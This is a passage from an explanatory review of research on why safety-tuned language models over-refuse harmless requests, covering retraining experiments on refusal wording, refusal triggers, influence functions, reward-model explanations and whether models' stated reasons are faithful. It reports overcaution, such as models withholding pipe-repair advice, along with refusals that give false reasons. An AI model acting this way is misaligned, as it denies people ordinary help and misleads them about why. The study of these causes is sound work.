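Kim and Kim started from a public collection of safety examples, most of which (1,922 of 2,163) answer a request with a refusal followed by an explanation. They sampled 256 of them and had a larger Llama model rewrite each reply to open with one short refusal sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist you with that request", followed by at least two sentences of reasons. They then deleted, moved or reworded these parts to make several versions of the 256 examples. They trained a copy of each base model on each version, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers, using the same settings throughout.

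The table shows how often the copies of Llama-3.1-8B complied. XSTest and OKTest supply the harmless questions, and AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct the harmful ones.

| Safety replies in the training data | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
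| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

The model in the first row refused the balloon question, and the reasons-only model answered it. On XSTest, the reasons-only model answered 71% of the 250 harmless questions, compared with 39%, a difference of about 80 questions. Compliance was highest when the reasons named the action, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal". Compliance was 66% when the reasons referred only to "this kind of behavior" as illegal.

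Dropping the refusal sentence reduced safety only slightly. The largest increase in harmful compliance was from 2% to 6%, or from 0% to 2% when GPT-5.1 judged the same comparison.

The reasons-only replies were about four times as long as the refusal sentence alone, so length might have explained the gap in compliance. To test this, Kim and Kim cut the reasons-only replies to their first sentence, which made the two kinds of reply almost equal in length. Compliance on XSTest was then 74%, so length doesn't explain the gap.

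They repeated the main comparison on seven other base models, with 2 to 72 billion weights. In all eight, the reasons-only version answered more of XSTest's harmless questions than the version with both parts, by 19 to 37 percentage points. The difference between the first two rows of the table is less consistent. Training on the refusal sentence alone gave higher compliance than training on both parts in four of the eight models and lower in the other four.

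More safety data worsened Llama's over-refusal when the training replies consisted only of the refusal sentence. Compliance on XSTest fell from 48% with 256 examples to 16% with 2,048. When the replies gave only reasons, compliance stayed between 70% and 75%.

The scoring may exaggerate these gaps. The judge's instructions count a reply as a refusal if it includes any disclaimer or ethical caution, even when the requested information follows. A model that has learned to open with an apology will therefore score badly even when it goes on to help. Kim and Kim checked the judge against human raters using only replies from the reasons-only model, so we don't know how well the judge agrees with people about the models that apologize.

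### What matters about the opening sentence

The sibling models' training differed only in the refusal sentence. That sentence contains an apology, declines the request, and is worded much the same in every reply. Any of these three features could be what matters, and Kim and Kim tried to separate their effects.

First they put a fixed greeting, "Thank you for asking!", in front of the reasons. The greeting neither apologizes nor declines, yet Llama's compliance on XSTest dropped from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with the refusal sentence. In the other three models they tested this way, compliance fell by 11 to 20 points. The models withheld answers rather than just adding a caution to them. For example, when asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, the model trained with the greeting thanked the user, called work on pipes "complex and potentially dangerous", and recommended a plumber. The reasons-only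 model explained how to use epoxy putty.

They then kept the refusal sentence but worded it in 15 different ways. This raised Llama's compliance from 39% to 55% and Mistral's from 49% to 63%. Qwen's rose only 6 points and Gemma's did not rise, so repeated wording is at most part of the cause, and it may not contribute in every model.

A fixed opening may let the model decide at the first token whether to refuse, using whatever cues in the request predict refusal, which would fit the greeting result. Without a fixed opening, the first words of the reasons depend on what the user asked for, so the model has to attend more to content to learn to produce them. The entropy of the first token on XSTest also supports this explanation, averaging 0.25 for the model trained with the refusal sentence and 0.84 for the reasons-only model.

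The stock apology explains why one sibling model refused the balloon question and the other didn't, but that doesn't show the apology was essential. The model might still have refused if its training replies had all opened with a friendly greeting instead.

Kim and Kim also tested whether the refusal sentence makes models associate refusing with particular words. They picked five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot") and trained one version of each model for each word. In the training data for each version, the refusal sentence appeared only in the 51 or so replies to requests containing that word. The other replies gave only reasons. They then asked 50 harmless questions about each word.

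In Llama, the result for "shoot" was clear. Compliance was 72% in the version trained on the refusal sentence with "shoot", and 88% to 90% in all the others. The result for "money" was less clear. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% in the version trained on the "money" sentence, but it also fell to 42% in the other four, so most of that drop was not due to the word. For "kill", compliance fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions.

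The pattern is more convincing across all four models. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and word, the version trained on the refusal sentence with that word answered the fewest harmless questions containing it, and in the other two it tied for fewest. If the words made no difference, that version would come last in only about four of the 20.

### Harmless remainders of harmful requests

Kim and Kim changed only the replies in the training data. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues examine the requests. A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording. For example, a request for help faking a customer testimonial might begin with "Can you help me" and mention making a video and endorsing a product. Training a model to refuse the whole request may teach it to refuse the harmless parts too.

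Xue and colleagues extract these leftover cues, the refusal triggers, in three steps:

1. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lists the harmless events in a harmful training request.
2. It rewrites the request so that these events remain and the harm is gone.
3. The researchers send the rewrite back to GPT-4o and keep it only if GPT-4o answers. Otherwise they repeat the extraction.

For a request about stealing documents from an office, the resulting trigger is a question about how to "access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office legally and securely". GPT-4o added the last three words, so the trigger contains slightly more than the remainder described in the definition.

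They then tuned a version of Llama 3 on the harmful requests and tested it on the triggers. The training minimizes a weighted sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

The first sum covers harmful requests $x_h$ paired with refusals $y_r$, and the second covers harmless requests $x_b$ paired with answers $y_a$. With $\alpha = 1$, the model trains on refusals only. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword the triggers in three stages, each further from the training text than the last. The table gives the refusal rates.

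| Harmless request | Before tuning | Harmful data only ($\alpha=1$) | Harmless data mixed in ($\alpha=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same details, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The rise from 3.6% to 100% is weak evidence for triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse everything, and this one also refused 96% of the loosest rewrites. The last column is more informative because its refusal rate falls by 26 points as the wording moves away from the training text.

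Even that fall might have occurred because the model reacts less to vague requests. The loosest version of the filing-cabinet request asks how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment", which is vaguer as well as less like the original. To rule this out, a researcher could extract triggers from the whole set of harmful requests but train the model on only half of it. If the model refused triggers from the half it was trained on more often than those from the other half, vagueness couldn't be the reason.

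### Adding harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

If triggers cause over-refusal, training the model to answer them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues compared training on about 22,000 general harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, with training on 248 harmless examples they made from the triggers. These are the refusal rates on five sets of harmless requests, rounded to whole percentages.

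| Harmless requests | Llama 3 before tuning | Llama 3, general | Llama 3, matched | Qwen2.5 before tuning | Qwen2.5, general | Qwen2.5, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogue (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% | 3% | 43% | 15% |
| Counterparts of harmful requests (JBench-B) | 10% | 96% | 56% | 6% | 90% | 75% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Database code (SQL-1k) | 1% | 99% | 5% | 0% | 74% | 1% |
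| Hard questions from OR-Bench | 17% | 100% | 59% | 10% | 100% | 52% |

The 248 matched examples did better than the 22,000 general ones in every row. But Xue and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that the method brings refusals below the level before tuning. Nine of the ten rates are above that level and the tenth equals it. In a second set of ten comparisons, with other training methods, only two fall below it. The repair is partial, since the tuned Llama 3 still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench questions, compared with 17% before tuning.

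Matched examples also made the two models less safe. The models complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests in any of three test sets when trained with general examples, and with between 1% and 8% when trained with matched ones.

The maths row is odd because arithmetic problems have little in common with harmful requests, yet Llama 3 trained with general examples refused 96% of them, far more than it refused of ordinary dialogue. Triggers can't easily explain this. Perhaps the model learned to answer requests that looked like Alpaca's and refuse all others. Xue and colleagues suggest that technical tests improved most because whether words like "inject" and "drop" are alarming depends on the setting. That makes sense for database code but not for school maths.

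Another of their experiments is stronger evidence that harmless training examples must closely resemble the harmful requests to prevent many unnecessary refusals. When they built the examples from the looser rewrites instead of the triggers themselves, Llama 3's refusals of ordinary dialogue rose from 21% to 55% or 60%, about the same as with Alpaca.

The study does not control for the effect of tuning itself. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) include such a control in a similar experiment in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They tuned one copy of the released chat version of Llama 3 8B on harmful prompts paired with safe replies, and another on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. They then tested both on harmless requests with elaborate framing like that of disguised harmful ones. Refusals rose from 20–22% to 74–84% in the first copy, but only to 28–32% in the second. Tuning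 itself therefore accounts for 8 to 10 points of the rise, and the harmful prompts with safe replies account for most of it.

Gupta and colleagues then alternated the harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless ones that had the same elaborate framing. This partly reversed the earlier effect, as matched harmless examples had in the trigger study. Refusals dropped to between 30% and 51%, while compliance with harmful prompts rose by 3 to 5 points on their main safety test. The harmful prompts and their order were unchanged, and a control with twice as many ordinary prompts showed that longer training didn't explain the change.

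### How training on one request changes the reply to another

Each training step adjusts the weights to make a refusal $r$ more likely for some training request $x$. The same adjustment changes how likely a refusal is for every other request $x'$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \log p(r \mid x') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p(r \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p(r \mid x)$$

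Imagine a model with two weights, in which the gradient is $(2, 1)$ for the house question, $(1.5, 1)$ for the balloon question and $(0.5, -1)$ for the bread question. The product with the house question is $2 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 1 = 4$ for balloons and $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 1 = 0$ for bread. If $\eta = 0.1$, one step on the house question raises the log probability of refusing the balloon question by 0.4. This makes the refusal about 1.5 times as likely and leaves the bread question alone. (Some methods use products like these to estimate an example's influence without retraining.)

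In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of similarity while tuning three base models on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. Refusals of harmful requests and of harmless look-alikes, such as "How to kill a python process", rose together. The similarity between the two groups was high from the start and stayed roughly constant, so more of the same training would not have separated them. For part of the training, even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form had about a 10% probability of being refused.

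Lu and colleagues also intervened on the supposed cause. Before safety tuning, they added a stage that pushes apart the activations for harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and they report less over-refusal afterwards. This is stronger evidence than the measured similarity. However, they trained the extra stage on the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, one of their five tests of over-refusal, so improvement on that test is weak evidence.

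### From retrained models to a particular refusal

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, and none of these comparisons repeats a training run with different random choices. Kim and Kim's eight base models make up for much of this when the claim is about average refusal rates. But the balloon example is a single question, and the same model retrained on the same data in a different random order might answer it.

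To attribute that one refusal to the stock phrase, they could train each sibling ten times and ask every resulting model the question. If nine of the ten models trained with the phrase refused and only one of the ten trained without it did, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 0.001$ by Fisher's test). Repeating the training would be affordable for an eight-billion-weight model because there are fewer than 1,300 training examples.

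The order of training stages can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to refuse both harmful requests and questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. When safety training came first, the model refused harmful requests but lost much of its general ability. With the order reversed, it learned both kinds of refusal and kept that ability. Explaining a model's refusals would therefore require knowing the order of its training as well as the data used.

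The results on triggers call for more caution than those on the refusal sentence. Xue and colleagues used models of seven or eight billion weights, and two of their three starting models were "uncensored" versions, which others had modified to refuse less. Such models may relearn refusal in unusual ways. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which they list as a limitation. This method would miss a refusal that only gives reasons, like the reasons-only sibling's reply to the house question.

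These findings don't establish why a company's own model refuses requests. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of XSTest's harmless questions, more than any version Kim and Kim trained from the same base model. They note that the safety data behind such releases are undisclosed, so outsiders can't delete the stock phrases and retrain. Their experiment identifies something that can cause over-refusal in a model like Meta's, but it doesn't show whether this caused any particular refusal by Meta's model.

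Developers can run the test on their own data. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI compared models trained to refuse or comply with models rewarded for being as helpful as safety allows. In controlled experiments, the models rewarded for helpfulness within safety limits gave fewer outright refusals and more partial answers. A model may therefore refuse rather than give partial help partly because it was trained only to refuse or comply fully.

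OpenAI reports the same shift between two released models, the older, refusal-trained o3 and GPT-5. They presumably differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence, though only OpenAI can repeat them.

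## Tracing refusals to single training examples

Retraining on altered data shows the effect of a whole set of example replies, but not which single examples made a model refuse the balloon question. Kim and Kim trained each of their models on 1,280 examples, so leaving them out one at a time would take 1,280 more training runs, and several times as many to average out chance. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls such tests computationally infeasible in most cases. Researchers therefore estimate each example's effect from one trained model, a method called training-data attribution.

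### Giving one example a little more weight

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics for this purpose. Instead of removing an example $z$, they imagine giving it a small extra weight $\epsilon$ during training. The trained weights would then be

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\big]$$

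where $J$ is the model's average error over all $n$ training examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is its error on a single one. For a very small $\epsilon$, the weights move at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

The minus sign means that the weights move towards a better fit to $z$, as in an ordinary training step. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error, and it measures how steeply that error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movements that would worsen the fit to the other examples and enlarges those that would hardly affect it.

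To apply this to a refusal, let $f(\theta)$ be the log probability that the model refuses the balloon question. The influence of $z$ on the refusal is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

A positive score predicts that extra weight on $z$ would make the refusal more likely. Removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$. Without $H$, the formula reduces to the product of gradients used earlier to show how training on the house question affects the balloon question.

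A model with one weight and four training examples shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the error on each example is $(\theta - a)^2/2$, with $a$ equal to 1, 1, 1 and 5. Training sets $\theta$ to the average, which is 2. Since $H = 1$ and the gradient for the last example is $2 - 5 = -3$, that example's influence on the weight is 3. The formula predicts that removing it would lower the weight by $3/4$, to 1.25, but retraining without it gives 1. The estimate falls short because removing one example in four is a large change. With 1,280 such examples, the estimate would be off by less than 0.1%.

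Koh and Liang also found a close match on a real task, using a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, $H$ would have about eight billion rows and as many columns, so researchers have to approximate its effect.

### Why the scores can disagree with retraining

The formula assumes that training has a single best endpoint, but a neural network has many, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined why influence scores often fail to predict what happens when someone removes an example and retrains a network from scratch. Besides the dependence on the starting point, they identified two large sources of mismatch. One is the term researchers usually add to $H$ to keep the estimated weights near the present ones. The other is that training tends to stop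 before the error reaches its minimum, so more training would change the weights even if nobody removed anything. For most networks, the errors from the approximation itself were at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the scores are instead fairly accurate estimates of how the trained model would change if it fitted this example less well but kept its other predictions close to what they are now. Koh and Liang's successful test on a small neural network measured this kind of change, since they removed an example and continued training from the existing weights.

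The foil for an influence score on the balloon refusal is therefore a model close to the current one. A model trained from scratch without the example is a different foil, and it might refuse for other reasons.

Even exact retraining could be misleading about the influence of a single example. All 256 safety replies in the training data of Kim and Kim's refusing model opened with a refusal sentence. Removing one leaves 255, so every example might have an influence near zero even though the refusal sentence caused the difference between the two sibling models. The same problem arises when a request contains two trigger words and either one is enough to cause a refusal.

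Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the scores on groups of examples. They mainly studied abstention, in which a model declines because a question has no reliable answer. For each of four models, they picked equal numbers of training examples from the top and bottom of the influence ranking, 2.5% of the data at a time. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. This was despite the high-scoring examples including one that seems likely to teach abstention, a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a reply that declined because she is fictional.

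Rewriting the replies while keeping the questions worked much better than deleting examples. The model abstained more when the new replies abstained and less when they answered, and both effects were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen examples. The scores were evidently useful for finding examples where a different reply would matter, even though they didn't predict the effect of deletion.

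The results for safety refusals, from one model with seven billion weights, were similar. On all five tests that used harmful requests, deleting the training examples scored as most favourable to refusal weakened refusal less than deleting random examples did, or not at all. If the scores were accurate, it should have weakened refusal more.

Luo and colleagues also report that rewriting the top-scoring replies as refusals cut the model's score on XSTest from 0.516 to 0.252, while rewriting random examples cut it only to 0.504. They interpret the larger drop as over-refusal. But the score also fell to 0.252 when they rewrote the same top-scoring examples to encourage compliance, so it can't be measuring unnecessary refusals alone.

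### From a training pair to "I can't"

An influence score is a single number, and it doesn't tell a developer what an example taught the model. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, try to add that information by tracing each example's effect on a simple description of when the model refuses. They apply the method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta:

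1. Convert the activations at the tenth layer into 12,288 sparse features, and keep the 75 whose average differs most clearly between harmful and harmless requests.
2. Record these features for $n$ test requests in a table $X$, and the log probability of the opening "I can't" in a list $Y$.
3. Fit a ridge regression, which gives each feature a coefficient for predicting $Y$ and penalises large coefficients.
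4. Take one training step on a single example, a request paired with a reply.
5. Measure the changes $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$, and calculate how the coefficients would change.

The regression has an exact solution:

$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For small changes, the coefficients shift by approximately

$$\Delta W \approx \underbrace{U^{-1}\big(\Delta X^\top Y - \Delta U\,W\big)}_{\text{feature part}} + \underbrace{U^{-1}X^\top \Delta Y}_{\text{output part}}, \qquad \Delta U = \Delta X^\top X + X^\top \Delta X$$

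The feature part comes from changes in how the model represents the test requests, and the output part from changes in how readily it opens with "I can't". The regression is associative because it only shows which features accompany refusal. The training step is an intervention, so the method measures how that intervention changes the association between features and refusal.

This invented example has two test requests and one feature, which measures alarming wording. The feature is 2 for the balloon question and 1 for the bread question, and the log probabilities of "I can't" are −2 and −6. With $\lambda = 5$, we get $U = 4 + 1 + 5 = 10$ and $W = (2 \times -2 + 1 \times -6)/10 = -1$. A training step then raises the balloon question's feature to 2.5 and its log probability to −1. The feature part of the change in $W$ is $(0.5 \times -2 - 2 \times -1)/10 = 0.1$ and the output part is $2 \times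 1/10 = 0.2$, so $W$ rises to about −0.7. Refitting the regression gives −0.69.

The coefficient in this example also has the wrong sign. It is negative, even though "I can't" is more likely where the wording is more alarming and a line through the two points would slope upwards by 4. This happens because Habibi and colleagues' regression has no constant term. Log probabilities are negative and the features never are, so the regression needs negative coefficients just to match the average log probability.

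Most of the largest coefficients in the real regression were negative, even for features that respond to harmful content. Habibi and colleagues suggest that some of these features mix unrelated topics and that others detect content the model often fails to refuse. They have separate evidence for a feature that responds to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. The model refused 32% of the 50 requests that activated it most, compared with 43% overall. For features without such a check, the negative coefficients could be due to the missing constant in the regression.

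### What the 200 pairs did

Habibi and colleagues analysed 200 training pairs. Half were requests from a safety dataset paired with refusals that opened "I can't provide this", and half were ordinary harmless requests paired with answers. All 200 pairs moved the religious and ethnic feature's coefficient towards refusal, even those with answers, but the refusals had a much stronger effect. Both kinds of pair changed the feature itself by similar amounts, so the difference came mainly from the output part, where training on refusals had made the model more inclined to say "I can't".

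Single pairs also affected features that had little to do with their content. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog shifted a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as one might expect. It also shifted features for ethnic stereotypes and trivia questions towards refusal, and one for copyright requests towards compliance. Habibi and colleagues call this interference. If it reflects the model's real behaviour, it could explain why training a model to refuse a violent request can also lead it to refuse harmless ones, including requests that share no obvious refusal trigger.

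However, the dominant effect depends on how the features are ranked. The violence feature ranks first for the warthog pair because the pair's effect on it was unusual compared with other pairs' effects. In absolute terms, the trivia feature shifted three times as much (0.94 against 0.30). For another pair, a refused question about anatomy, Habibi and colleagues rank features by absolute shift, and a feature for general harmless enquiries comes first. They suggest that the pair may teach the model to be less informative in general. But the pair's effect on that feature was only slightly above the average for the 200 pairs, so it is weak evidence of a problem specific to this pair.

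All these attributions apply to the regression, which predicts the model's refusals poorly. Habibi and colleagues compared the regression with always guessing the more common outcome.

| Test requests | Majority guess | Regression | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only, natural mix of refusals and answers | 62.6% | 67.3% | 4.7 |
| Harmful only, equal numbers of refusals and answers | 50.0% | 63.9% | 13.9 |
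| Harmful and harmless | 68.0% | 69.6% | 1.6 |

The last row matters most for over-refusal, but its gain of 1.6 points is close to one standard error with about 1,000 test requests. A cruder rule that predicts a refusal for every harmful request and an answer for every harmless one would do better. It would be right about 81% of the time, because the model refused 62.7% of harmful requests and 1.2% of harmless ones. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the regression is a rough surrogate and misses any influence outside its 75 features.

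The single training step is a further simplification. Real tuning takes many steps, and an example's effect depends on what the model has already learned when the example is used. The 200 pairs are also not known to be among the examples Meta used to train its model. Habibi and colleagues added each pair to the finished model's training, so they were studying how further training on that pair would change the model. Explaining why Meta's model already refuses a question would require Meta's own training examples.

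### Removing the flagged pairs

Habibi and colleagues then tuned the model on all 200 pairs and on smaller sets that left out the pairs their method flagged. An automatic rule flagged 86 pairs using the total score $\sum_j \Delta W_j W_j$. This score is positive when a pair strengthens the existing coefficients, which isn't the same as making refusals more likely. In the invented example, the training step made "I can't" more probable, but the score is $0.3 \times -1 = -0.3$.

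In a second approach, two of the researchers reviewed 48 of the refusal pairs. They marked a pair as misaligned if none of its ten most affected features was both relevant to the request and shifted in the right direction. They removed 34 pairs on this basis. A language model then judged the first 30 tokens of each reply to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The refusal counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

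| Model | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 85.0% | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97 | 38 |
| Without the 86 pairs flagged automatically | 80.0% | 96 | 36 |
| Without the 34 pairs flagged after review | 84.0% | 96 | 28 |

The largest accuracy gain over full tuning was 4.5 points, or nine requests out of 200. The model refused ten fewer harmless requests but answered one more harmful request. Accuracy was still slightly lower than before tuning.

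This doesn't yet show that the method found the pairs responsible for over-refusal. All 34 removed pairs were refusals, leaving 66 refusals and 100 answers, and removing any 34 refusals might have lowered over-refusal. Habibi and colleagues list the lack of a random-removal control among their limitations. They also list having one training run per condition and some overlap between the requests used for selection and testing. A fair comparison would be to remove 34 refusal pairs at random, repeat this several times, and count how often the result matched 28.

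The paper also evaluates the models by the probability of "I can't" and reports a gain of 2.4 points for the reviewed set. These figures are hard to interpret. The paper describes the log probabilities as very low even for refused requests, with cut-offs near −28 (a probability below one in a trillion), but it also reports that the untuned model's average probability of "I can't" on harmful requests is 63%.

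A study of another behaviour gives a further reason to test attributions by retraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied models that become harmful in general after training on a narrow set of bad advice. They found internal features that caused this behaviour when steered, then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated those features most. Training on these documents did not reliably produce the behaviour, but training on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. A document can therefore strongly activate the right feature without being a likely cause of the behaviour, perhaps because the form of a reply matters as well as its subject. Kim and Kim's results on the opening sentence suggest that form matters for refusals too.

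### What the reward model preferred

With reinforcement learning from human feedback, there is often no example reply to trace a refusal to. The language model writes its own replies, and a second model, the reward model, scores them. Developers train the reward model to imitate human choices between pairs of replies, then adjust the language model towards replies with higher scores. If that process produced the balloon refusal, part of the explanation would be whatever led the reward model to give refusals high scores.

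Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, look for such properties by editing replies. Given a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_+$ and a rejected reply $y_-$, they ask GPT-4o to pick out the words relevant to some attribute, such as helpfulness or politeness, and to rewrite the reply around those words. It makes the preferred reply worse in that respect, or the rejected reply better. They do this for 15 attributes, one of which is whether the reply avoids answering. An edited version $y_+'$ of the preferred reply is a counterfactual if it now loses:

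$$r(x, y_+') < r(x, y_-)$$

where $r$ is the reward. If it still wins or draws, it is a semifactual, a change that leaves the outcome as it was. The same test applies in reverse to edits of the rejected reply.

Imagine that a reward model gives a refusal of the balloon question 1.2 and an answer 0.8. The usual formula turns this difference into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.4}) \approx 0.60$ that a person would prefer the refusal. Edits might then produce these (invented) rewards:

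| Edited reply | Reward | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal without its apology | 0.6 | Answer |
| Refusal without its safety advice | 1.1 | Refusal |
| Answer with a warning added | 1.4 | Answer |
| Answer with an extra step added | 0.9 | Refusal |

This reward model would be rewarding the apology, and the answer would score higher than the refusal if it included a warning. A developer who saw this could look for human choices that favoured apologies, and would have reason to expect a model trained on these rewards to give cautious answers as well as refusals.

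Two reward models can also prefer the same refusal for different reasons. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a user asked about a phone number, and both models preferred a reply that withheld private information. The first model's preference flipped when edits made the reply less polite or less relevant, among other changes. The second model's preference flipped only when edits changed how informative the reply was or how it handled sensitive information. This difference is consistent with their training, since only the second model had trained on comparisons about harmlessness.

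Some of the rewarded properties were clearly accidental. Jiang and colleagues compared 110 evasive replies, such as "What do you mean?", with versions that added "the hell". The five reward models they tested scored the rude version higher in 15% to 75% of cases. The two largest, with eight billion weights each, did so least often.

The edits are too broad to isolate a single property with confidence. On the harmlessness comparisons, the average word-level edit distance was 0.65, where 0 means no change, so a typical edit altered much of the reply. An edit meant to make a reply more relevant might also add a warning, and either change could cause the flip. Smaller edits would help, as would control edits of the same size that leave the attribute unchanged. The method may also fail to find a flip. It found flipping edits for both replies in 69% of the harmlessness comparisons, but in only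 33% of comparisons from a set with much longer replies.

A reward model's preference also doesn't directly determine whether a language model refuses, because during training the reward model can only score replies that the language model produces. If the language model almost never answered the balloon question, an answer would rarely be rewarded, even if the reward model scored it far above a refusal. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a language model on the rewards they explained. To show that rewarding an apology causes refusals, a developer would have to train two copies of the same language model with reward models that score apologies differently, and compare how often the two copies refuse.

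## The reasons the model itself gives

Most users will never steer or retrain a model, so they look for its reasons in its reply and, if that doesn't satisfy them, ask. The sibling model that refused the balloon question gave a reason unprompted when it declined to explain anything that might cause "harm or damage". The user could have replied "Why?" and got a longer answer. A reasoning model would also have written out a chain of thought before refusing.

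A stated reason is a faithful explanation if it matches what produced the refusal. A reason can be true without being faithful: "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is correct whether or not the law influenced the reply. Reasoning that the model writes before it refuses can help cause the refusal, whereas an answer to "Why?" comes afterwards and can only describe the cause. The reason in a refusal message often follows "I'm sorry", by which point the model has already begun to refuse.

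### The reason in the refusal message

Li and colleagues also sorted the reasons their 16 models gave for refusing harmful requests. The reasons below come from the 77% of responses that provided none of the requested output.

| Stated reason | What the model cites | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The harm, illegality or impropriety of the request | 70% |
| None | Nothing of substance | 23% |
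| Policy | Its own rules, guidelines or programming | 6% |
| Capacity | Something it lacks, such as a tool, knowledge or a body | 1% |

Two of the researchers independently sorted a sample of 100 responses and agreed on every stated reason. GPT-5.5, which sorted the full set, matched the human labels for 72 of the 77 refusals in that sample. The figures are therefore a good record of what the models wrote.

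Li and colleagues sorted the replies by wording alone, so the categories don't show why the models refused. For instance, the distinction between policy and ethics depends on where the wording places responsibility. "My guidelines don't allow this" places it with the developer, while "this could hurt someone" places it with the request. The same safety tuning could produce both sentences.

Kim and Kim's retraining experiment shows that the wording of refusals can vary widely while models refuse about as often. Their Llama models refused nearly all harmful requests, whether they were trained on replies that contained only a stock refusal sentence or on replies that gave only reasons. Li and colleagues' scheme would presumably classify the first group's refusals as giving no reason and the second group's as ethical.

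Something similar may explain the large differences between the 16 models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its. The two Llama 3.1 models also mostly refused without a reason. Li and colleagues note that these three models are older than the others and often used a template, and they suggest that cruder safety training is the cause. Apologies have changed even more. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in at most 4%. Concluding from the 70% that models refuse out of ethical concern is as risky as concluding from the drop in apologies that they have become less sorry.

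Arditi and colleagues steered a Gemma model into refusing a question about yoga, so the cause of the refusal is known. The model's stated reason was that the information is dangerous, which would count as an ethical reason. This is plainly false of yoga, but it could still be a faithful account of why the model refused if the steering made the model represent yoga as dangerous.

For ordinary over-refusals, unfaithfulness is more likely, since the models that Zhao and colleagues tested seemed to represent most of these requests as harmless. If such a model tells a user that her question is dangerous, the reason is wrong about the question and probably wrong about the model too. (The shares in the table come from harmful requests, so they don't tell us how often this happens.)

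Even a faithful reason may not answer the user's question. "It could cause harm" doesn't explain why the model refused the balloon question but answered one about baking bread, since an oven can also hurt someone. Some causes of a refusal are also unlikely to appear in the message. The toy shop's assistant may not mention the shop's instructions, and a separate filter may block a request before the model writes anything.

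### Asking for a change and then trying it

A general answer to "Why?" is hard to check. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, got round this by asking models for something testable. In their example, Llama 2 reads a CV and says that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software job. The test then has two steps:

1. Ask the model for a minimal edit to the CV that would make it say yes. It changes a biology degree to one in computer science.
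2. Open a new conversation, give the model the edited CV, and ask the original question.

The model answers yes, so the explanation passes. The test needs a new conversation because in the old one the model might answer yes only because the user had just asked for an edit that would produce that answer.

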